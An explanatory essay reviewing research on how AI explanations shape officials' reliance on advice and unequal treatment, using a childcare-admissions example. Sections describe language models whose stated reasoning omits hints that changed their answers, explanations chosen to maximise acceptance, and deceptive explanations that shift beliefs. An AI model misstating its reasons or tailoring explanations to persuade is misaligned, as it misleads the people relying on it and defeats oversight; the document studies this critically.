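An authority can also change the procedure around an explanation without changing the explanation itself. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", small obstacles meant to make people think before they accept advice. In a nutrition task, participants had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or record their own decision before seeing it.

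These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out in their summary that they also reduced reliance on right advice. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. An authority could accept some complaints if it led to fewer errors, but would want to know whether the result holds for other decisions.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They recruited 300 people for the task of predicting which university students would drop out. About half saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and the others used the two-step procedure. Deciding first raised the odds of ending up with the AI's wrong answer by about 58%, with no clear difference between participants who saw explanations and those who did not. It also took longer, at 16.4 minutes on average compared with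 13.8. (The sizes of the two-step groups match those of two groups in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, so the two papers probably share participants and don't count as independent evidence.)

Participants who had already answered seem to have become more open to the AI's suggestion after working on the case themselves. This surprised the researchers, because if participants didn't care much about the task, they should have kept their first answer to save effort.

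The results may conflict because thinking harder helps people more in one task than in the other. People can judge a plate of food by considering its ingredients one at a time, but they can't look up whether a student will drop out. Spillner and colleagues' participants got only 67% of cases right before they saw the advice, and the effort may mainly have shown them how unsure they were. That would have made them more willing to accept a second opinion, as the less confident participants were in Cohen and colleagues' puzzles. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

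The choice of comparison probably matters less. Buçinca and colleagues compared the two-step procedure with a simple explanation, whereas Spillner and colleagues varied the procedure and the explanation separately. This difference can't easily explain the opposite result, because Spillner and colleagues found that deciding first increased over-reliance whether or not people saw an explanation. The choice of cases might explain it, since their participants all saw the same four wrong suggestions and a few misleading cases could have affected the outcome, although the statistical analysis made some allowance for differences between cases.

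Cohen and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that one answer holds for every task. Participants corrected errors least often when they saw explanations from language models in one task, and most often when they saw them in another. The effects of procedures may vary just as much. In an experiment with veterinary radiologists that Spillner and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to agree with the AI when they decided first. Professionals who know the subject may have more reason than online participants to stand by a first decision.

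### When the officer and the software make the same mistake

Spillner and colleagues counted every final answer that matched wrong advice, even when the participant had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The two-step procedure may do harm in these cases, because the advice looks like independent confirmation of the participant's first answer.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether two photos showed the same man, and the AI advising them was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 86 people did the task without advice, with advice from the start, and with advice that appeared only if it conflicted with their first decision. These are the results for the two versions with advice, scaled up to 1,000 pairs of photos.

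| Error | Advice from the start | Advice only after a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no advice | – | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

When people decided first and saw the AI's advice only if it conflicted with their decision, they accepted wrong advice 9 times, compared with 21 times when they saw the advice from the start. But in another 19 cases they made the AI's mistake on their own and nothing prompted them to look again, which brought the total number of shared errors to 28. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

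An office might like this procedure because officers would reconsider only the files on which they disagreed with the software. But if both had used an outdated certificate, the file would pass without a second look. To find shared errors, the authority would have to give another officer a random sample of the files on which the first officer and the software agreed.

Letting people ask for advice did not solve the problem either. In another face-matching experiment, 80 participants asked for advice on about a quarter of the pairs and were then more likely to follow it. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw the advice.

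A third experiment, with 77 participants, always showed the advice but let people ask how similar the AI rated the two faces. They asked for 12% of pairs when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. After asking, they followed the advice less often than on other pairs, even when it was right. Because most of the AI's advice was right, about 88% of the recommendations they asked about were correct.

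If an admissions officer using good software rejected every recommendation that seemed odd, most of her overrides would be wrong. Her suspicion is useful only if she can then find out whether the recommendation is right, for instance by opening the certificate. Extra steps that make her hesitate without giving her anything to check may just replace some errors with others.

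## Explanations that misstate the reasons for the advice

An explanation can be accurate in everything it says about a family and still be unfaithful if something else determined the advice. An officer who opens a certificate to check a recommendation may therefore be wrong to assume that the certificate influenced it.

People who complain about bad explanations often run several problems together. It helps to separate four of them:

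| Problem | Childcare example | What the officer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation of wrong advice | "Second parent part time, 6 points", from an outdated certificate that the software did use | A newer certificate in the folder |
| Wrong explanation of right advice | The Bunkyo child's total of 21 is correct, but the text credits the 5 points for living in the ward to a sibling rule | A mismatch with the points table |
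| Plausible explanation that leaves out the real cause | The score depends on the postcode, and the text cites working hours | Nothing in the file |
| Explanation chosen to win acceptance | The supplier tries several wordings and keeps the one that officers override least | Perhaps the style, since every fact may be true |

An explanation can have more than one of these problems. For example, one that a supplier chose because officers accept it may also leave out the real cause of the advice.

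A faithful explanation of wrong advice is the least worrying of the four cases, because anyone who checks the explanation can see the error, as when the highlighted path ran through a wall in the maze experiments.

### A score that depends on the postcode

Suppose a town buys software that estimates each family's need for childcare on a scale up to 100. The software has learned to use a single fact, the postcode. Every family in the north of the town gets 70 and every family in the south gets 40. The explanation beside the score never mentions postcodes. It cites the parents' working hours, which happen to go with the postcode in this (invented) town:

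| | North, score 70 | South, score 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents work full time | 80 families | 20 families |
| At least one parent works part time | 20 families | 80 families |

An officer opens a file from the north and reads, "High need, because both parents work full time." Two certificates confirm their hours, and long hours are a sensible reason for needing childcare. She would see the same screen if the software really used working hours. To tell the difference, she would need to know what score the family would have received if its facts were different, but the file contains only the facts the family has.

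Looking at many files could even reassure her. Families with two full-time parents average 64 points (80 × 70 + 20 × 40, divided by 100) and other families average 46, so working hours seem to be worth 18 points. The difference disappears only if she compares families within the same half of the town.

The 20 southern families with two full-time jobs and a low score ought to give the game away. But a language model that writes the explanations can find another reason for them, such as grandparents who live nearby, and an officer who meets one such file in ten has little cause to connect them. Each of these families loses 30 points because of its address. (If the address stands in for income or ethnic origin, the explanation also hides discrimination.)

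Anyone who can rerun the software could check the explanation in seconds by changing one input at a time. Changing only the postcode lowers the score from 70 to 40, while changing only the hours leaves it at 70. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines the faithfulness of language models' explanations in similar causal terms, and gives a hiring example in which the reasons stated by GPT-3.5 hid the effect of a candidate's gender.

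### How feature attributions credit the wrong fact

An explanation can misstate the reasons for advice without anyone intending it. Even a careful feature attribution can credit the wrong fact, because there is more than one reasonable way to calculate the attribution when facts are correlated.

The northern family has 70 points and the average is 55, so the attribution has 15 points to distribute. One version of the calculation swaps each fact for other values, whether or not the resulting combinations are common. It gives all 15 points to the postcode and none to the hours. Another version asks how far each fact would change our best guess of the score. If we learn the hours first, the guess rises from 55 to 64, and the postcode adds the remaining 6. If we learn the postcode first, the guess rises straight to 70 and the hours add nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions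 are

hours: (9 + 0) ÷ 2 = 4.5

postcode: (6 + 15) ÷ 2 = 10.5

The explanation gives working hours 4.5 points, although the software does not use them. This is a fair summary of how knowing the hours changes the score we would expect, but a false account of how the software works. If the designers leave postcodes off the officer's screen because she can't do anything about them, working hours become the main reason she sees.

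Real software uses more than two facts. Twenty facts have over a million subsets (2^20), so attribution tools often take a further shortcut and calculate only a sample of them, and another sample may rank the facts differently. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists such instability as a common defect: explanations can differ even when the data and the model stay the same. It also describes an explanation that cites every available fact although most had no effect.

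Some tools fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one, and then explain the simple model. In our town, an imitation that used only working hours would predict a score of 64 for full-time families and 46 for the rest. It would look fairly accurate, because it would put four families in five on the correct side of the average, but it would attribute 9 points to working hours, which the real software never used.

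A language model can introduce further errors when it turns the attributions into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured how accurately several models did this. They almost always stated the prediction correctly, but the two small models got the direction of a fact's effect right only 71–76% of the time. Their mistakes tended to sound plausible. The small models described 51–59% of the favourable facts as unfavourable, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

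This happened, for instance, when a model had to explain a student's risk of failing although the three most influential facts all pointed towards passing. A childcare application can also easily be refused when its most influential facts favour admission. The Bunkyo child's address earned 5 points, but a weak model explaining a refusal might list it as a reason against the family. An officer with the points table could catch that mistake, but it would be much harder to catch with a predicted score.

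### Why a language model's reasons may not be the causes of its answer

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the model gives its answer first and its reasons afterwards, the reasons can't have caused the answer. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the answer, but so can everything else in the prompt, and the model may not mention all of it.

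Suppose a colleague has written "I'd give them the 3 points" in a family's file. The model reads this note along with the letter, recommends 3 points, and cites the parent's illness. The officer now believes she has two independent opinions, but the model may have based its recommendation on the colleague's note.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested for such influences by having twelve language models with publicly available weights answer 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

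The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was 53.9% when the hint was the professor's supposed opinion and 35.5% when it was the model's supposed earlier answer. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

An officer would probably see less than this, because models of this type write a long working text before the answer, and an office system might show only the answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the working texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the visible answers did. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its working texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), an analysis of the same data, reports that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of influenced cases, ranging from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another.

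These percentages vary with the evaluation and the method of classification, so they are not fixed properties of a model. An earlier evaluation that Young cites found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is higher, at 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the judge was more lenient. A second way of classifying Young's data raises the overall acknowledgement rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%.

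Researchers also dispute what such tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A model may also mention the hint only when comparing it with an answer it has already reached, so reasoning that names the hint can still be unfaithful. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers whether a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many steps. The researchers restart the model's reasoning from different points to find where the answer begins to shift. If the colleague's note works this way, the model might give the illness slightly more weight and overlook a sentence saying that the parent has recovered. Each stated reason would then have affected the result, but the officer would still not know why the family got the points.

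The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which used other language models to test whether a model's explanations help predict its behaviour, and found that on average they do. But about 7% of the explanations from the most advanced models, and about 15% from small ones, led every predicting model to the wrong conclusion. If the lower rate held for hardship letters, an authority with 300 letters would get about 21 highly misleading explanations, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

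### Wrong reasons for right advice

A wrong explanation may lead the officer to reject correct advice because the reason looks wrong, or to accept the reason and apply it to the next file. An authority might overlook these risks if it cares only whether the advice is right.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Don't Be Fooled*. They asked 160 online participants to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve with the support assigned to their group, then another six alone. The AI's advice was always correct. The incorrect explanations described features of another style, but mentioned only things visible in the picture.

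| Support (40 people each) | Correct with support | Correct alone afterwards | Change from first test, in points | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Advice, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Advice, incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

When people had support, they did significantly worse with incorrect explanations than with correct ones. Because the advice was always right, they could only have done worse because they overrode it. An incorrect explanation can therefore cause under-reliance.

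The evidence of lasting harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes impaired "procedural knowledge", meaning the ability to do the task unaided, but people who had seen incorrect explanations did not do significantly worse alone than any other group, and they still did better than on their first test. People who had seen correct explanations improved by almost the same amount as those who had seen only the advice, so the explanations apparently taught them little beyond what the advice did.

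The last column has the clearest sign that people learned something false. Participants who saw incorrect explanations described the styles significantly less accurately than those who saw advice alone, although the difference from the group with correct explanations could be due to chance. So a new officer who reads that a sibling rule produced the Bunkyo child's 5 points might process the file correctly but later misinform a parent who phones.

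According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), some earlier studies found that explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, while others found that nonsensical or inaccurate explanations could damage it. The paper also describes a bird-identification experiment in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. The findings on trust probably differ partly because people can react to a bad explanation only if they know enough to recognise it.

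### Explanations with no basis at all

In the postcode example, the stated reason at least correlates with the score. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2023) used explanations with no connection to the advice. Eighty people listened to short clips of ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They could then change their answers after seeing predictions from a supposed AI, which the researchers had arranged to be right exactly half the time. Half of the participants also saw justifications that ChatGPT had written around randomly chosen lines of the lyrics.

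These justifications did not make people more likely to follow the predictions. When the prediction contradicted their first answer, participants in both groups switched about 8% of the time. Ten people without explanations and seven with them switched at least once. The group with explanations reported somewhat more trust (median −0.22 versus −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people answered those questions, and the study found no significant differences.

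This result is only weak evidence against the experiments in which narratives raised acceptance. People switched so rarely that an explanation could hardly have reduced switching, and with 40 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate increase. Most of these participants also had their own opinions about pop songs and were content to keep them.

Some justifications praised the singer's delivery, although participants knew that the AI had only the artist, the country and the lyrics. None of the participants remarked on this, which is more troubling for childcare. Most of the 23 people who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, and only one pointed out that they contradicted one another. An officer could check whether an explanation mentions a fact that isn't in the file. If it does, the software either has another source or made the fact up.

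### Explanations chosen to win acceptance

In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) based an experiment on the idea that a navigation company might take money from a shop owner to send drivers past the shop. Fifty people saw maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time, and picked one. An AI agent then recommended a route that was typically longer, with an explanation that gave no real justification, and the participants chose again.

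One agent wrote a long, entirely truthful text about topography, traffic signals and other general matters, and another compared its route only with slower ones. Each changed people's minds more than 43% of the time. An agent that recited formulas did so 15% of the time, and one that flattered people on their "discerning taste" did so 18% of the time.

The study reports that 88% of participants changed their route at least once, but this figure exaggerates the power of a single explanation, because everyone saw several. If someone met each of the four agents once and decided independently each time, the chance of at least one change would be

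1 − 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.85 × 0.82 = 77%

A plain table that ranked the routes by speed but recommended a bad one without explanation changed people's minds 10.7% of the time. At that rate, about 36% of people would change their minds at least once in four attempts. Comparing the explanation styles is more informative, because all four explanations were empty, yet two of them changed people's minds more than twice as often as the other two.

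Participants also preferred the agents that had misled them most. When they could choose one for their car, 40% chose the long-winded agent and 38% the one that made selective comparisons. A supplier that asked officers which explanations they preferred, or tried to reduce how often they overrode the advice, could arrive at the same two styles without intending to deceive anyone. For Cem, such software might point out that his family has greater need than three others that also sent letters. That could be true, but it would draw attention away from Ben, whose family sent no letter.

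Choosing a longer route on a map has no real consequences, so the experiment shows how style can persuade people but not how often it would persuade an official. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 589 people rated the truth of statements from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI, and could then revise their ratings. When the AI wrongly labelled a false headline as true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points. An explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model, added another 0.32, so the false label accounted for about two thirds of the total increase.

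Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. This comparison was unplanned, and the difference may partly reflect people's starting beliefs, since someone whose belief is already roughly correct has further to move when the feedback is wrong. Explanations whose conclusion did not follow from their premises were less convincing, so officers can look for this flaw. But people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably better protected.

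An admissions officer would usually see such explanations under her own authority's name. The review by Blanchard and colleagues covers advisers presented this way, but it had no participants and found very few direct studies, so it doesn't establish whether an organisation's name makes people check less. It does point out that an authority that presents its software as reliable or already vetted may suppress the doubt its warning notice is meant to create. In one of the experiments it reviews, explanations also made answers seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions, so an authority shouldn't take officers' satisfaction as evidence that its explanations are sound.

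### Readable models, tests and rule traces

The postcode software uses one simple rule, and anyone who read it would object at once. An authority that uses only models a person can read doesn't need attributions that approximate them. But someone has to read each model, preferably before the authority buys it, because an officer with a queue of files won't. The reader may also miss a variable that stands in for postcode. Distance to the nearest station looks harmless, but in some towns it would separate north from south almost as well as a postcode. No one can read a language model in this sense, so this remedy can't be used for hardship letters.

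If the model is too complex to read, the authority can test the explanations. The simplest test is to change the fact that an explanation cites and run the software again. In our town, the tester would change the working hours in all 200 files, see that no score changed, and know that the explanations were wrong, even if she didn't suspect the postcode. To find the real cause, she would have to think of changing the postcode too.

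This test can also raise false alarms. If a letter describes both an illness and an eviction, and either would justify the points, removing the illness doesn't change the points even though the software did take it into account. A language model's answers may also vary from one run to the next, so the tester has to repeat each comparison. Even a good result describes the explanations as a group, so an officer can't use it to tell whether the one on her screen is among the few that mislead.

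Rule traces avoid most of this when the program that adds up the points also prints the trace, because the trace is then a faithful list of the rules the program applied. A language model can still be used if it only fills in the inputs. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into program code, and the code works out the answer. For admissions, the model would extract "142 hours" from the certificate and an ordinary program would apply the points table. The officer would still have to check the 142, but she could rely on the calculation that follows.

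A list of rules that a language model writes after choosing a score looks just like a rule trace but has none of these advantages. An authority should therefore ask its supplier which program produces the list. It can also test this by changing an input and checking whether the total changes as the rules require.

The model's judgement of a hardship letter can't be turned into a sum in this way. Masters and colleagues suggest that AI systems should, where possible, present information in a standard format and leave out the recommendation. The software could show the officer the relevant sentences of the letter next to the hardship rule and let her decide on the 3 points. It would then give no advice whose reasons it could misstate, but it could still mislead her by leaving out the sentence about the parent's recovery.

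## How explanations affect unequal treatment of applicants

Many people who call for explanations hope that officials will see when the advice disfavours a group and correct it. If the software that scored families by postcode had listed the postcode among its reasons, for example, an officer could have objected. But an officer who notices a bias still has to override the advice on the right files, and when places are scarce, moving one family up the list moves another down.

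### Which refusals an officer overrides

Suppose software advises an officer on hardship points in a town with established families and newcomers. In each group, 50 families qualify. The software wrongly recommends refusing 10 of the qualified established families and 20 of the qualified newcomers. It also correctly recommends refusing 30 established families and 20 newcomers, so it recommends 40 refusals in each group. The officer feels uneasy about the advice and overrides eight of the recommended refusals.

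| Which eight refusals she overrides | Qualified established families still refused | Qualified newcomers still refused | Gap | Families wrongly given points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (for comparison) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Established families, at random | 8 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Four from each group, at random | 9 | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Newcomers, at random | 10 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Newcomers, only wrong refusals | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

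The last four rows have the same number of overrides, but the gap ranges from 2 to 12. Overriding newcomers' refusals at random narrows the gap considerably, but it also gives points to four newcomers who don't qualify. Each of them may take a place from a child like Ben, whose family may also be new to the town.

It also matters whether the bias comes from the software or the officer. If the software treats both groups alike and the officer doesn't, her overrides can bring back the inequality that the software avoided.

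### Explanations that mention gender

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl asked 600 online participants to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. The AI's advice was wrong for six, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third also saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance". The researchers had trained a separate model on each vocabulary and chosen biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone received the same advice.

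| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Right answers | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Women professors taken for teachers | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Men professors taken for teachers | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Gap between these, in points | 19 | 24 | 10 |
| Women teachers taken for professors | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
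| Men teachers taken for professors | 58.9% | 67.0% | 60.4% |

Participants who saw explanations with gendered words rated the AI as less fair than those who saw explanations with job-related words (2.5 compared with 3.5 on a five-point scale) and overrode it more often. Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest. But participants who thought the AI was unfair overrode more of both its correct and incorrect recommendations, and neither kind of explanation improved accuracy.

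The gendered words roughly halved the gap between women and men professors. About half of this reduction came from fewer mistakes about women (down 4.7 points) and the rest from more mistakes about men (up 5.0 points). If an authority got this result with nursery places, it would help some families who deserved a place by turning away others who also deserved one.

When explanations highlighted job-related words, the gap grew, and Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that such explanations reinforce stereotypes. But the highlighted words may simply have made participants answer "professor" more often. Participants misjudged women professors as often as before, and the gap grew only because they misjudged fewer men. They also mistook more teachers for professors, and the increase was nearly as large for women (7 points) as for men (8).

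The gap compares women professors about whom the advice was wrong with men professors about whom it was right, so even an unprejudiced participant would show a gap if she sometimes followed the advice. The differences between the columns are more informative than the size of the gap itself.

The fairness ratings should worry software buyers, because the two models gave the same advice, including the same mistakes. A supplier could make its product look fairer by replacing a sensitive fact with more acceptable ones that correlate with it, and officers would have less reason to object.

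### People who know about the bias and follow the advice

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans from a private US lender, using an AI's predictions of who would default. There were 2,512 participants, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made the lender the most money.

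Participants whose bonuses depended on whether the borrowers repaid still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when the explanations appeared purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. It is hard to attribute the avoidance to the effort of reading, since financial explanations take effort to read too. Chan interprets it as wilful ignorance, in which people preferred not to learn that the advice they were about to profit from was discriminatory.

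An admissions officer earns no bonus when a family turns out to be a good choice, but her manager may count the files she closes. An explanation that reveals a penalty for newcomers makes a file slower and more unpleasant to decide, so she may stop opening explanations if she has to click to see them.

Overriding the AI's advice was also easier in Chan's experiment than it would be in admissions. According to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants considered two $10,000 loans and could approve both or only one. Someone who disliked the penalty could therefore help the disfavoured borrower without refusing the other, whereas an admissions officer with one place left can admit one applicant only by refusing another.

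Professionals may react differently from online participants. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional acted as either an employer or a lender and chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

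About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, so someone using the generic AI might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers had also told these participants that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

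Professionals advised by the generic AI followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Without advice, the professionals had somewhat favoured women. The generic AI's advice led them to favour men instead, while the fair AI's advice removed the gender preference. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often did not follow the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice changed their choices on average, but their own stated preferences for certain kinds of applicants affected those choices about as strongly with either AI as without one.

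Money may again have influenced decisions, since the generic models predicted performance more accurately in the researchers' tests (about 91%, compared with 84.5% for the fair models). In later interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice. Everyone who received advice also saw the grades, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed the discriminatory advice even more without the grades. The advice still changed decisions even though the penalty for women was visible and people were warned.

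### A bias that almost nobody noticed

Participants in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues could see the bias on the screen, whereas Kuhl and Bush (2025) hid it in *When Bias Backfires*. Their participants acted as hiring managers and made 60 choices between pairs of candidates, the first 20 alone, the next 20 with an AI assistant, and the last 20 alone again. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. When a man competed with a woman, the assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others.

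Half of the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B had scored higher on education. These explanations were false, because gender alone determined the recommendation in these cases. But the rejected candidate did have a lower score on the attribute cited, so the explanation would have seemed correct to anyone who checked the scores.

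Of the 294 people in the analysis, 8 reported noticing a systematic bias. They were responding to an optional question about whether they had noticed anything about the tool, and about a third of participants gave no real answer. More people might have reported a bias if asked about it directly. Still, 51 people tried to work out how the assistant decided, and suggested patterns such as a preference for education or for the candidate on the left.

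Explanations made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the assistant. In later choices between equally qualified candidates, however, people who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted towards the other gender. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps without people being aware of it. Alternatively, participants who repeatedly read that a woman had only just missed out may have come to think better of the women.

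The reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The evidence comes from 130 people in four groups, the only participants who had seen pairs of equally qualified applicants both before and after using the assistant, and the experiment followed them for just 20 more decisions. If the reversal is real, it would be a problem for an authority, because officers who had worked with biased software would carry a bias into the files they later decided alone, and the direction of that bias would depend on whether the software had provided explanations.

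### Selective adherence and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People may also apply their own stereotypes to advice that contains none. Selective adherence means following advice more often when it agrees with a stereotype about the applicant's group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for it in the Netherlands in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*. Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three teachers after a trial period. For each teacher, they saw a written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others read that consultants had.

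The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the assessment. They saw no explanation of the score.

Most people overrode the score. In the first study, with 605 citizens, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did when it came from consultants. In the second study, with 904 citizens, this teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. The third study repeated this with 1,345 civil servants. The figures below show how often participants of Dutch descent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

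| Participants and source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, all | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, all | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret the result for citizens as evidence of selective adherence, but the evidence is rather thin. The difference is between about 47 of 383 people and 35 of 409, and it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042, or 0.083 two-sided). Nearly all of it comes from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the difference was one percentage point. The study was too small to establish that the two sources differ, but it gives little support to the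 idea that people follow AI advice in particular more readily when it fits a stereotype.

The civil servants did the opposite, and were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag applications for childcare benefits as high-risk, with nationality as one of its inputs. Officials then checked the flagged applications by hand. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those with a foreign background, and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority found both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations discriminatory.

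The scandal concerned childcare payments and fraud checks, not nursery admissions. It is also weaker evidence of selective adherence than it may seem, because detecting selective adherence would require comparing how officials treated families of different origins to whom the algorithm had given the same risk score.

A third of the civil servants brought up the scandal themselves when asked for an example of a public body that uses algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. But the civil servants may also have wanted to make a good impression, since a panel with links to the government had invited them, or they may differ from other citizens in some lasting way. The survey can't separate these explanations, or show how long such alertness would last.

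Earlier research that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe gives clearer evidence of selective adherence. A study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky accepted low risk scores more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with similar scores. In experiments by Green and Chen, lay participants followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white one.

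An explanation could strengthen this tendency by giving the officer a respectable reason for a decision she already favours, or weaken it by giving her something to check. None of the three Dutch studies tested either possibility.

### Explanations about the software's fairness

An officer who sees one file at a time can't tell whether the software treats groups differently, so it might help to tell her. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to decide whether to grant parole. Participants decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice and a chart that showed how strongly the AI was biased against an ethnic group and which facts contributed.

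The researchers measured each participant's bias as the difference between her accuracy for one group and for the other, ignoring the direction. This difference was smallest with the chart, and they conclude that the chart made people fairer. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and a difference of this kind shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody is biased at all. For someone who is right 60% of the time, as these participants were, chance alone produces an average gap of about

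0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

where n is the number of decisions about each group.

| Condition | Decisions per group | Gap expected from chance, in points | Reported gap by ethnicity | Reported gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 28 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| With advice | 8 | 20 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With advice and chart | 16 | 14 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

The reported gaps are no larger than unbiased people would produce. Daish and colleagues say they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers beforehand and found it insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The advice was right only half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts, so nobody could have used them to find biased recommendations. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such charts work or that good ones would fail.

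A good chart would also need a definition of fairness, and whether it shows any bias can depend on which definition is used. In the hardship-points example, the software gives points to 40 of 80 established families and 30 of 70 newcomers.

| Definition | Established families | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants who get points | 50% | 43% |
| Share of qualified applicants who get points | 80% | 60% |
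| Share of those given points who qualify | 100% | 100% |
| Share of those refused who don't qualify | 75% | 50% |

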